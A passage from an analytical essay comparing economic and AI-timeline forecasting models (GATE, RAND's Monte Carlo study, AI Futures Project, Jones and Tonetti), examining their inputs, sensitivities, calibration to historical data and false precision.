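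His estimate has held up worst on AI's abilities, as METR's results show. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, now expects AI to improve, downgrade or eliminate about 40 percent of the world's jobs, according to Kurtenbach. Jobs are not the same as tasks, but it is hard to see how AI could affect that many jobs and be useful in only 20 percent of the economy's work.

The OECD's estimate of how much AI will raise productivity growth has hardly changed despite two years of rapid progress in AI. In December 2024 it estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to US productivity growth. Two years later its range was 0.2 to 0.6 points, according to Xinhua, on condition that people use AI more widely and intensively than they do now. The two ranges may not cover the same countries or measure productivity in the same way. The OECD points to how people work, with fewer than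 10 percent of individuals using AI every day and most firms that have adopted it yet to reorganise around it. Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026) describes another OECD report from 2026, which gives separate ten-year estimates for slow, medium and fast adoption in seven rich countries.

So the low estimates were too pessimistic about what AI would be able to do, but much more accurate about how quickly firms would use it. In the first two or three years, adoption mattered more than ability. That may change, because firms can catch up with AI's existing abilities without waiting for further progress.

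### When a wrong second year matters

A year without a boom is strong evidence against a theory that predicts one that year, but weak evidence against a theory that predicts one at some point in the next few decades. Suppose someone considers two theories equally likely. Very fast growth in 2027 has a 95 percent chance under the first and a 1 percent chance under the second. After an ordinary 2027, the probability of the first theory should fall from 50 percent to about 5 percent. If the first theory instead predicted that fast growth would begin in some year between 2027 and 2056, with each year equally likely, its probability would fall only from 50 to 49 percent.

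GATE's mistaken 23 percent figure depends on the planner's $25 trillion of AI spending in 2025, which never happened. Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional forecasts, which hold only if its assumptions do. That doesn't excuse this error, because GATE calculates investment itself instead of taking it as an input from users. Its investment rule therefore failed in the first year. The same rule sets the pace of spending in every later year, so the dates in the default run are no longer well supported.

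The link between compute and automation has not had a fair test, because nobody built that much compute. Under the default settings, AI learns no new tasks until its capability is about 80,000 times that of the largest training run at the start of 2025. If training compute keeps quadrupling every year and software improves at GATE's starting rate of 70 percent, the largest run will reach that level near the end of 2030. Systems that use as much running compute as the model allows could reach it towards the end of 2027. With realistic spending, then, GATE's curve would imply that AI has added little to growth so far. If anything, the curve rises too late, since AI can clearly do more in 2026 than at the start of 2025.

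The claim that full automation would bring very fast growth is even further from being tested. It gives no date, so ordinary growth in 2027 would not be evidence for or against it. Ordinary growth also gives little support to the opposite view. The record so far fits Conversable Economist's expectation that the effects of AI will look modest for a decade or two, but it also fits the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario. All three of the Institute's scenarios start from the same level of AI use in mid-2026, and nearly all the difference in GDP between them comes after 2027.

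Epoch AI doesn't stand by the first years of GATE's default run, and it also warns that the model predicts poorly in the last ones, near and after full automation. The years in between might be more reliable, but they depend on the early years, which determine how much compute exists and when. A user could start from actual spending instead. Even then, Epoch warns that GATE sometimes fails to find the best plan, and advises users to change a setting slightly and see whether a surprising result survives. For now, the part of GATE worth using is the general pattern that growth speeds up as automation spreads.

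The Anthropic Institute's scenarios will face a test sooner. Their formulas for the spread of AI imply the following shares of all work done with it, compared with 1.4 percent in mid-2026:

| Start of | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17% |
| 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

By early 2028, we should be able to distinguish the extreme scenario from the modest one using surveys of how firms use AI, probably before we can do so using GDP figures. Distinguishing the modest scenario from the substantial one will take longer, because they differ by less than a factor of two in 2028 and the starting figure could easily be wrong by that much.

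## What do Monte Carlo runs and scenario ranges tell us?

GATE's default run gives a single path because it uses one value for each input. Some of those values could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, so forecasters often run a model many times with different inputs and report how widely the results vary. In the Monte Carlo method, the modeller gives each uncertain input a probability distribution, draws a random value from each distribution, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. If 5 percent of the runs give growth above 20 percent a year, 20 percent growth is the 95th percentile.

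### Two uncertain inputs

Suppose AI's contribution to annual growth equals the percentage of work firms hand over to AI each year times the growth each percent brings. The best guesses are 4 percent and 0.5 percentage points, which give 2 percentage points of extra growth. Each true value has a 90 percent chance of lying within a factor of three of its best guess, and its logarithm follows a bell curve.

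If the two inputs are independent, a very high value of one usually comes with an ordinary value of the other. But they may well be correlated, since more capable AI would probably both spread faster and add more wherever firms use it.

| Correlation between the inputs | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | Chance of more than 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.1 | 9.5 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.9 | 13.4 | 2.3% |
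| 1 | 2 | 4.9 | 18 | 4.2% |

Correlation between the inputs doesn't change the median, but full correlation makes a boom of more than 20 points nearly six times as likely. Drawing every input independently therefore affects the estimated probability of extreme outcomes, even if the modeller did it only for convenience.

### A thousand runs of RAND's model

The think tank RAND has applied the method directly to growth. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people do their work. In Agent World, AI agents can also replace workers and researchers, and output is

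Output = capital^0.35 × [technology × (workers + ω × agents)]^0.65

where ω is the number of workers that one agent replaces. The number of agents depends on how much compute the economy has and how many agents each unit of compute can run.

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's range into slices and draws from every slice so that no part of the range goes untested. Unusually, the report also grades the evidence for each input:

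| Input | Range | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Saving rate | 20–30% of output | well established |
| Share of output invested in compute | 0.3–10% | limited evidence |
| Workers replaced by one agent | 1–10 | highly speculative |
| Agents per unit of compute | 0.00001–0.01 | highly speculative |
| First year in which agents can replicate themselves | 2026–2030 | pure speculation |

Without AI, the economy grows by 1.8 percent a year. Growth averages 2.0 percent in Tool World and 5.8 percent in Agent World. The study's headline gap of 3.8 percentage points is the difference between these averages, but the median gap is 2.6 points.

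Over twenty years, a gap of 2.6 points in annual growth makes the Agent World economy about 1.7 times as large as Tool World's by 2045, but the average ratio across all runs is about 3.6. A few extreme runs can raise the average that much, so the median is a better guide to a typical run. A single run in which Agent World ended up a thousand times larger would add 1 to the average, and Sytsma reports that some runs gave gaps of several orders of magnitude.

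The number of agents per unit of compute and the share of output invested in compute influence the gap most. The first has a thousandfold range, and Sytsma doesn't say how the draws are spread across it. If all values are equally likely, about 90 percent of draws fall between 0.001 and 0.01. If each tenfold step is equally likely, only a third do, and the median is 16 times lower. Sytsma also doesn't mention any correlation between the inputs, although a society that could run more agents per unit of compute would have good reason to invest more in compute. Including that correlation would make extreme growth more common.

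The range is hard to reconcile with Sytsma's reasoning. The appendix puts the brain's computing power at 10^15 operations a second, which is also GATE's figure for one H100 chip. Running all day, one chip could do the work of about four agents who each work 5.7 hours. But even the most favourable value in the range requires a hundred such chips per agent, three times as many as GATE requires for its hardest task. On this input at least, Sytsma seems too pessimistic about AI, despite presenting Agent World as an upper bound.

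Sytsma also sorts the runs by the share of researchers who are AI agents. In runs where that share is 90 percent or more, Agent World grows at least 25 percentage points faster than Tool World by 2045. Runs with a lower share show much smaller gains, which Sytsma takes to suggest that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits. But the share in these runs was high because agents were cheap and investment was large, and both also raise growth directly. To find the effect of an adoption policy, Sytsma would have to vary the policy while holding the other inputs fixed.

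### Forecasting the date of automation

Most Monte Carlo work by the forecasting groups produces dates for AI milestones, not growth rates. An early example, Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, started from an estimate, based on the human brain, of the compute needed to train AGI. It then calculated how partly automated research would bring the date forward.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that Davidson's settings gave AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and within three years, updated inputs moved his model's forecast about a decade earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, which takes the same approach to training requirements, gives 2034 with its median inputs.

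The AI Futures Project's model replaces the brain estimate with trends in what AI systems can do. It has three stages. The first ends with an "automated coder", which could replace a leading AI company's whole programming staff. The second ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which could also replace the company's human researchers, and the third ends with superintelligence. The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of the model's 33 inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

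Each forecaster in the group enters his own distributions, runs the simulations, and then adjusts the results by hand. Eli Lifland's figures from December 2025 were:

| | Simulations | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, median date | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| Automated coder, 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 |
| Superintelligence within a year of the automated coder | 26% | 30% |
| Superintelligence within three years of it | 43% | 60% |

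He moved the dates later mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data, which the model leaves out. He then made the later stages faster because the model also leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

Unlike RAND's study, the model deliberately correlates some of its inputs. In runs where AI gets better at programming quickly, it also tends to get better quickly at judging which experiments are worth running. Improvements in this research judgement speed up at least as sharply as in the group's previous model in 17 percent of all runs, but in 35 percent of runs that reach a superhuman coder by 2027. Drawing the inputs independently would understate this link between reaching a superhuman coder early and progressing quickly afterwards.

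### Measurements, surveys and judgement

In August 2026, AI Futures Project published a simpler calculation with three inputs. It starts with how much AI speeds up programming at leading AI companies today. The gain (the speed-up minus one) then doubles at a fixed interval until it reaches the level of an automated coder. Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses were a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. With those values, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months.

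The first input is something that people have tried to measure, but the estimates disagree. Holding the other two at Kokotajlo's values gives:

| Source for today's speed-up | Speed-up | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| METR's study, low end | 1.04 | April 2030 |
| METR's study, high end | 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Kokotajlo's judgement | 2 | May 2028 |
| Survey of Anthropic staff | 4 | September 2027 |

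Both sources are probably biased. METR thinks its figures are too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part, and Anthropic's staff may overestimate how much their own product helps them. Kokotajlo's value of 2 is a reasonable compromise, but the choice of source moves the date by two and a half years. Surveys and measurements can narrow the range for an input like this one, but choosing a value still takes judgement. There is nothing to measure yet for another input, the number of agents that a unit of compute can run.

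The group's forecasts have changed quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the model came out. In August he gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised METR. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI down.

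A single uncertain estimate of the present pace was enough to move everyone's forecast substantially. Forecasters should respond to evidence, even if that means revising often, but a reader in August who took the percentiles as a stable measure of what was known would have trusted them too much.

### What all the runs have in common

Monte Carlo runs draw their inputs at random, but they all use the same equations. More runs make the results more precise without correcting any errors in the equations.

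The AI Futures Project has documented such an error in its own work. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, along with a model of when a superhuman coder would arrive. That model implicitly assumed that software research never gets harder. It also had a bug in how it estimated the help that researchers would get from AI along the way, and it left out the compute needed for experiments. With median inputs, the old model gave January 2027 and the new one gives December 2031:

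| Reason for the change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the milestone, including the fix for research getting harder | about 2 years |
| Adding compute for experiments | about 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | about 1 year |
| New estimates for other inputs | about 1 year |

So about three of the five years come mostly from how the group built the model. The new version gives only a 9 percent chance that the coder will arrive before the old version's median date. Running more draws from the old model could not have revealed this, because research did not get harder over time in any of them.

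RAND's model has a similar weakness. Sytsma barely varies the rate at which ideas get harder to find across the 1,000 runs. In the notation used earlier, the equation as printed gives a β of about 0.55, compared with the estimate of 3.1 that Trammell and Korinek cite. One sign differs between the text and the equation, but β is at most about 1.45 on either version. Ten times as many researchers would eventually make technology about twice as good as it would otherwise have been if β is 3.1, five times as good if it is 1.45, and 66 times as good if it is 0.55.

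This input appears to matter very little in the study's ranking because Sytsma lets it vary by only 0.03 in either direction. Yet Sytsma finds that a change of just 0.01 shifts the growth gap by nearly a percentage point. Such rankings depend on how widely each input is allowed to vary as well as on the model, so an input can look unimportant because the modeller was too confident about its value.

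Even a result that looks like a probability can come from a quirk in the equations. Tool World grows faster than Agent World in about 2 percent of runs because the research equation for Agent World leaves out the boost that AI tools give to human researchers in Tool World. Without that boost, Agent World falls behind when agents are scarce. Sytsma attributes these runs to inefficient agents and a lack of compute, but if the equation included the boost, Agent World would almost never fall behind.

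Building a second model with different equations can reveal structural errors. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 inputs instead of 33. Its median date for automating more than 99 percent of AI research is late 2032, and in most of its runs research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. This suggests that the forecast of very powerful AI in the 2030s doesn't depend on the finer details of the larger model. But both models assume that growth in compute and better algorithms will keep producing automation, so their agreement can't confirm that assumption.

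In August, AI Futures Project checked one input to its model, the compute needed for an automated coder, by estimating it in three ways: from the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, from the speed-up in programming, and from AI companies' revenue. It combined the results in a weighted average. The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The increase in confidence seems fair for this input, but the same people chose the values for all three methods, and the rest of the model was unchanged. The group says it tried not to look at the results while choosing but may still have favoured values that fitted its existing views.

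### GATE's presets

*GATE* supplies presets, which are complete sets of input values, and a plausible range for each input. Users can change any value within its range and see the new path. This makes it easy to see which assumption drives a result, but GATE doesn't assign probabilities to the paths.

A run with every input set high or low is an unreliable guide to the limits of what is plausible, because the combination can be far more extreme than any single setting. In the two-input example, setting both inputs to their 95th percentiles gives 18 points of extra growth. If the inputs are independent, the chance of exceeding that is 1 percent, not 5. With ten such inputs multiplied together, the chance of exceeding the all-high result would be about one in ten million. An all-high run can also be too mild if the permitted ranges are too narrow.

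In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Fradkin tested one of GATE's least certain inputs, the "FLOP gap fraction", which determines how far AI must progress toward the capability needed for every task before automation starts. Reducing it from 0.55 to 0.4 moved the surge in growth from 2027 to 2028. Fradkin found this suspicious, since nobody has a good idea of the right value.

A one-year shift may sound small, but the default run reaches each level of capability unusually fast because of its enormous spending on AI. Lowering the fraction to 0.4 means that AI needs about 40 times more capability before it can learn any new tasks. Suppose instead that training compute quadruples every year and software improves by 70 percent a year:

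| FLOP gap fraction | AI starts to learn new tasks |
|---|---|
| 0.8 (highest permitted) | August 2027 |
| 0.55 (default) | late 2030 |
| 0.4 (lowest permitted) | late 2032 |

At a realistic pace, this one input moves the start of automation by about five years. The date of automation depends on something nobody knows, so this sensitivity isn't evidence that GATE is badly built, but it makes any single date from the default run nearly worthless as a forecast. A Monte Carlo version of GATE would be an improvement because it would show the five-year spread. But every run would still use GATE's automation curve, whose shape Benzell and Fradkin thought unjustified.

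### Standard errors, fan charts and scenarios

Mainstream economists express uncertainty in several ways, each of which covers only part of it. When they estimate a number from data, they usually report a standard error. If an estimated elasticity is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1, the 95 percent range is roughly 0.3 to 0.7. This range accounts for chance variation in the data, but only if the statistical model is right. It doesn't include uncertainty about whether an elasticity between labour and capital is the right number to use for tasks, which was the main difficulty with GATE's estimate.

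Sensitivity tables show how a result changes when one input changes. Aghion and Bunel do something similar by calculating low and high results from Acemoglu's formula. Their range shows how much of the disagreement comes from the inputs, but it doesn't show how likely any result is or account for effects the formula leaves out.

Central banks often publish fan charts, in which a forecast widens into bands of decreasing probability. They commonly base the width of the bands on the size of their past errors, then adjust it by judgement. If earlier forecasts of next year's growth typically missed by 1 point, a forecast of 2 percent would have a 90 percent band from about 0.4 to 3.6 percent. Past forecasts went wrong for many reasons, including bad equations and unforeseen events, so the bands cover structural error, which random draws of inputs do not. But they cover it only for a future that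 resembles the past, and no record of forecast errors includes an economy in which machines took over most of the work.

Scenarios without probabilities, like the three from the Anthropic Institute, are the most limited kind of claim. They describe what would follow if AI improved and spread at a given pace. This helps with planning, but readers who want odds have to supply their own, and many will treat the middle scenario as the forecast. Korinek and colleagues partly addressed this problem with their survey, which worked like a Monte Carlo simulation that preserved the correlations in people's beliefs.

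### Honest spread or false precision?

Reporting a Monte Carlo distribution is more honest than reporting a single default run, provided that readers understand that the distribution follows from one set of beliefs in one model. The modeller has to state how uncertain each input is, and a planner can see how bad or good the extremes could be. Sytsma, for example, uses the whole distribution to calculate how large Tool World's safety benefits would have to be to justify giving up Agent World's extra output. The result is 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on how much the planner dislikes risk.

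The false precision comes from how people report the results. RAND's evidence can't support a figure as precise as 3.8 points, because the input that affects it most is a guess with a thousandfold range. It would be more informative to give the growth gap separately for cheap and expensive agents, and to say that nobody yet knows which to expect. The 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which came from one set of simulations in August, is also too precise. Brendan Halstead, whose inputs produced it, thought it too confident and lowered it to 60 percent.

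Halstead's correction was a guess, but forecasters now have some past revisions to base such corrections on. Updating the inputs of Davidson's model moved its forecast date about ten years earlier, and rebuilding the AI 2027 model moved its forecast date five years later. The forecasting groups could use these revisions to set the width of their ranges, much as central banks use their past errors. Two revisions are a very small sample, but they provide evidence about structural mistakes, which more draws from the same model would not.

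## How closely are the models tied to data?

Forecasters can find a model's mistakes before its predictions fail, because they already have decades of data on growth, wages and investment. They can use these data to measure the model's inputs one at a time. They can also run the whole model over a past period and see whether it reproduces what happened. A third check is to compare predictions with later events, and GATE's default run did badly on this check for its first years.

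A model can fit the data poorly even when each of its inputs is well sourced. GATE's elasticity between tasks and Jones and Tonetti's estimate of past automation each have a source, but together, as noted earlier, they imply nearly twice as much productivity growth as the United States has had. Checking the two sources separately would not reveal this mismatch.

### Where GATE's numbers come from

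*GATE* gives a default value, a permitted range and a justification for almost every input, which is more than many economic models offer. The table sorts the main inputs by the evidence behind them. "Borrowed" means someone measured a related quantity and Epoch applied the result to AI.

| Input | Default | Permitted range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | $110 trillion | $105–115 trillion | measured: World Bank figures |
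| Computing per dollar of chips | 10^18 FLOP a year | 10^17 to 10^19 | measured: price and speed of the H100 |
| Largest training run | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | measured, roughly: Google's Gemini Ultra |
| Time to expand chip production | 2 years | 1–4 years | measured: 635 chip-factory projects, 1990–2020 |
| Elasticity between tasks | 0.61 | 0.17–0.83 | borrowed: capital and labour |
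| Effect of research spending, λ | 0.14 | 0.0625–1 | borrowed: a chess program |
| Value of extra consumption, η | 1.45 | 1–6 | borrowed: household saving in ordinary times |
| Compute needed for every task | 10^36.5 FLOP | 10^33 to 10^41 | guessed: the brain and evolution |
| FLOP gap fraction | 0.55 | 0.4–0.8 | guessed: researchers' expectations |
| Ceiling on software gains | 10,000 times | 50 to 100 million times | guessed: three rough arguments |

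Volunteers have improved the chess program, Stockfish, in public for years, so its records are the best available on how effort turns into better software. Those records gave an exponent of 0.4 for human effort. Epoch multiplied this by 0.35 to convert effort into money, then used the resulting 0.14 for chip research as well, so GATE's forecast of how fast a bigger budget improves chips depends on the Stockfish data.

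Better evidence has since appeared for software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the returns to research in three branches of AI. Their central values range from 1.2 to 1.9, so Epoch's figure of 1.25 for software is at the low end. The data are limited, according to the paper.

Some of the guesses are weak, such as the limit on how much software can improve. Epoch estimated it in three ways. The first starts from the smallest network that could in theory learn to classify a standard set of images, and gives a ten-billion-fold improvement. The second compares the computing needed to train AI with the computing a human brain does in 30 years, and gives a trillionfold improvement. For the third, Epoch assumed that algorithms could repeat their improvement of about 10,000-fold in the decade after 2014. Epoch chose the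 third estimate, and the other two are too high for users to enter in GATE.

The guesses also affect the predicted dates the most. If training compute quadruples and software improves by 70 percent every year, a twofold error in the price of chips moves the date of full automation by about four months. Varying the compute needed to do every task across its permitted range moves the date by nearly ten years.

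### Could GATE reproduce the past?

Epoch matched GATE to a few facts about its starting date. It set productivity so that the model produces the right world output in the first year, and set two constants so that chips and software initially improve at their recent rates. The starting share of automated tasks roughly reproduces what the world spent on computing by the 2000s. Epoch did not calibrate the model to match the history of growth, labour's share of income, or investment.

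GATE would not match past economic growth if anyone tested it, because it has no productivity growth outside AI and its economy barely grows without AI. If the world saves 27 percent of output, the figure that *GATE* cites, it saves about $30 trillion a year, of which $29 trillion only replaces capital that wears out. With the labour force growing by 0.25 percent, output grows by about 0.2 percent a year, compared with an actual average of about 3 percent.

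Epoch calculated the starting capital stock of $450 trillion by dividing annual saving by the depreciation rate, which is correct only for an economy that isn't growing. If capital grows by 3 percent a year, the same saving supports a stock of about $300 trillion, which is within GATE's permitted range. The error has little effect on a boom driven by AI, but a test against past growth would have revealed it immediately.

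GATE leaves out ordinary productivity growth, which removes the easiest way to test the model. With that growth added, a researcher could start the model in 2000, feed in actual spending on chips, and compare its results for output and the income earned by computers with the historical record.

GATE has two built-in checks that test whether the computer has found the best plan given the equations. One compares the planner's solution with a simpler plan, and the other changes how the model values very high consumption. A model with badly wrong equations could pass both. *GATE* acknowledges that there is very little evidence for many key inputs, and calls for a public collection of models with comparisons of their past performance.

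### Working backwards from US growth

Jones and Tonetti start from official figures for output, labour, capital and income shares in American private business from 1950 to 2023, and work out how fast machines and people must have improved to account for those figures.

TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year over the period, and capital earned 35 percent of income. Output per worker and labour's share imply that labour-augmenting productivity, which has the same effect as adding workers, rose by 2.3 percent a year. For TFP to have grown by only 1.2 percent, capital-augmenting productivity must have fallen by about 1 percent a year.

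A fall seems odd, since machines obviously got better. The explanation is that machines also took on more tasks. The same capital had to cover more work, which lowered its measured productivity, while workers crowded into fewer tasks and got more done in each. To remove this effect from labour's 2.3 percent, Jones and Tonetti subtract the automation rate divided by one minus the elasticity:

2.3 − 1.7 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ −0.1

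The remainder is the most that people's own improvement and all other sources of productivity could have contributed, and it is about zero. So nearly all TFP growth came from machines improving faster than people. Because capital earned only 35 percent of income, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

The paper's best-known calculation assumes that machines kept improving at the same pace after 1950 but never took over another task. Their work would have become steadily cheaper and, because tasks are hard to replace with one another, firms would have spent a shrinking share of their money on it. By 2023 capital's share of income would have been almost zero, instead of 42 percent, and further improvements in machines would have had almost no effect. TFP growth would have been at least 1 percentage point a year lower, a reduction of 87 percent.

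For individual industries, where the freeze usually starts in 1987, the loss ranges from 20 percent of TFP growth in computers to 57 percent in motor vehicles. These losses are smaller partly because they have had less time to build up.

These are lower bounds only if the tasks that machines took over used at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption by citing Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as long calculations. The counterfactual also assumes that engineers would have improved machines just as fast even if no more tasks could be automated. Jones and Tonetti concede that research would probably have gone elsewhere.

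The result supports the forecasting groups more than the paper's subtitle, *How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion*, suggests. If most growth since 1950 came from giving more tasks to fast-improving machines, then giving them tasks faster should raise growth. That is GATE's central mechanism, and the result links it to seventy years of data.

### From the accounts to two futures

To make projections, Jones and Tonetti add an equation for ideas, which improve both machines and people. They also need a curve for how well suited machines are to each task. They choose the curve's shape so that the model comes as close as possible to capital's actual share of income, given the share of tasks automated in 1950, 1975, 2000 and 2023. GATE's automation curve is not fitted to data in this way.

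They then run the model twice. In the first simulation, AI continues the pattern of private business, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been with constant growth. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Income then becomes infinite around 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

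The second simulation uses measured numbers, but it doesn't fit the American economy. Its growth starts at 4.2 percent and passes 6 percent by 2030, while the IMF expects 2.3 percent for both 2026 and 2027. The simulation is best read as a thought experiment about an economy made up entirely of computer makers.

Even the first simulation has parts that don't come from data. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at their tasks by 0.5 percent a year, a figure they chose "via introspection". To match history, they then need all other productivity to fall by 0.6 percent a year, and they assume this decline slowly fades to zero. The end of the decline would eventually add at least 0.6 percentage points to growth, more than the whole acceleration by 2075. Some of that acceleration may therefore come from this assumption rather than from automation.

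### Asking ChatGPT about 1950

No statistical agency records which tasks machines have taken over. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, rather than research assistants, to search the historical literature. They asked it to list, for each sector, 100 to 150 essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. They then asked how far each task was automated at ten-year intervals, and took the average.

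According to the answers, the automated share of private business was 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. The share left to people fell from 67 to 19 percent, an average of 1.7 percent a year.

A language model can summarise what historians have written about threshing or spot welding, but it has no obvious basis for estimating that 81 percent of today's essential tasks are automated. The published ChatGPT prompt for car manufacturing also mistakenly includes an instruction to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task, presumably left over from the agriculture version.

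If the automated share in 2023 were 64 percent instead of 81, the automation rate would be half as high, and the lead of machines over people would shrink from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1. Jones and Tonetti report that drop but not its effect on the freezing experiment. With a lead of 0.1 points and capital's share at about 35 percent, the experiment's lower bound on the loss falls from 87 percent of TFP growth to about 3 percent.

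In the January version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti called their use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in the results and said the numbers could change once they improved it. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. Repetition would reveal random errors, but it wouldn't show whether ChatGPT consistently overstates how much machines do.

The borrowed elasticity matters as much. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a set of slides from January, used 0.5. The March paper used 0.3, and by July Bayesian Investor was discussing a draft that used 0.2. The table covers the case in which the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. "Feedback" measures how strongly growth feeds on itself through automation and new ideas. Growth explodes if feedback is above 1.

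| Version | Elasticity | Growth lost by freezing automation | Feedback | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January slides | 0.5 | 134% | 1.40 | infinite income after about 178 years |
| March paper | 0.3 | 87% | 0.95 | growth of 19% a year |

A loss of 134 percent means that productivity would have fallen. Both versions fit the same history, and both show slow growth for decades, but they disagree about whether growth eventually explodes. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for the feedback:

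Feedback ≈ (0.5 + automation rate / (1 − elasticity)) / 3

The 0.5 is people's assumed rate of improvement, and the 3 is the growth rate of total output, both in percent. Feedback passes 1 at an elasticity of about 0.32 if the automation rate is 1.7 percent, or at an automation rate of 1.75 percent if the elasticity is 0.3. Neither input is known anywhere near that precisely, so fitting the model to seventy years of data hasn't settled its most important long-run prediction.

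### When past relationships stop holding

AI may change the parameters estimated from past data, which gives the forecasting groups a serious reason not to try harder to fit their models to that data.

Economists know a version of this argument as the Lucas critique, after a 1976 paper by Robert Lucas. In the data of the time, unemployment tended to be low in years of high inflation. This pattern depended on people expecting stable prices. When inflation surprised them, real wages fell and firms hired more workers. If a government deliberately raised inflation to lower unemployment, people would come to expect it, wages would keep up, and unemployment would return to its old level. A forecast of the policy's effect based on the estimated relationship would therefore be wrong, even though the relationship described the past correctly.

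Lucas's remedy was to base models on things that a policy wouldn't alter, such as people's tastes and the available technology. Coey doesn't mention Lucas but applies similar reasoning to Jones and Tonetti, and goes further, because with AI the technology isn't fixed either. AI may help scientists find and combine earlier results, which would lower β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. It may also help them choose better experiments, which would raise λ because each extra unit of research effort would achieve more.

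The March calibration has λ at 1, β at 3 and a feedback of 0.95. Raising λ to just 1.06 or lowering β to just 2.84 would push the feedback above 1. This sensitivity is a much better argument against treating 2.5 percent growth in 2075 as a forecast than the general complaint that the future may differ from the past.

Coey also points out that the model has one stock of ideas for everything, so it can't represent AI improving AI, or companies directing their research at the tasks that most limit output. Coey proposes, among other changes, adding a stock of digital labour that grows with investment in AI, which would put GATE's main mechanism into a model fitted to history. Coey concedes the economists' maxim that "it takes a model to beat a model", but hasn't built this one.

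Jones and Tonetti's data may be too old. Bayesian Investor notes that their series end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could have had much effect on them. But if forecasters wait for newer data, an acceleration may be well under way before they can detect it. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a purely mathematical paper, models a software explosion in which improvements arrive at random, and calculates how many an observer must see to tell acceleration from steady progress. If each improvement makes software 10 percent better, the formula gives about 29 at the usual 5 percent error rate, with the paper's illustrative settings. By then software is 15 times as good as at the start, and two thirds of the time to the model's singularity has passed. Real observers would need longer, since they don't see every improvement or know the initial rate.

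The defence succeeds against the claim that a model fitted to the past must be right about AI, but it does much less to support GATE, which also relies on the past. GATE takes its elasticity of substitution between tasks from decades in which machines did neither legal work nor programming, and its planner has the saving preferences of households whose incomes grew by a few percent a year. If AI changes these values, GATE's inputs are as unreliable as those of other models. Knowing that an old value may no longer hold is also a reason to use a wider range of values, but it doesn't help determine the new one.

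### What can an unfitted model rule out?

Economists usually reply that a model that doesn't have to fit past data can produce almost any result. That is a fair description of GATE's dates. The table is again based on training compute quadrupling and software improving by 70 percent every year, and it leaves out the use of extra running time.

| Settings | AI starts to learn new tasks | AI can do every task |
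|---|---|---|
| Earliest permitted start | October 2026 | late 2033 |
| Default | late 2030 | around the start of 2038 |
| Latest permitted start | early 2036 | mid-2043 |

GATE has the opposite fault on the eventual outcome, since every setting it permits ends in full automation. Data can't yet rule out a curve that levels off before then, because GATE's default curve keeps the automated share at its starting value until late 2030.

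Fitting a model to data would reduce this freedom but not eliminate it. Jones and Tonetti can use past data to estimate how fast automation has progressed and roughly how much it has added to growth, but not whether machines will ever take over the last few tasks. Similarly, fitting GATE to past growth would have corrected its starting point and perhaps its elasticity, but its final years would have been just as uncertain.

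Some newer work on AI research uses measurements available now. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) links the growth of AI's abilities to data on how long a task AI can complete. Earlier papers examined what would happen once AI did all AI research, but this one derives its conditions from how fast AI is taking over that research, which people can observe today. It still assumes that AI that completes longer tasks on a test will also do a larger share of real research, though next year's data could contradict this.

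### A curve fitted to twelve thousand years

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, based one model from the forecasting side on historical data. His 2020 paper, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fits a single equation to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The equation lets growth speed up as output rises and includes random shocks that can push the economy off its path for a time. With the best-fitting parameter values, output becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047.

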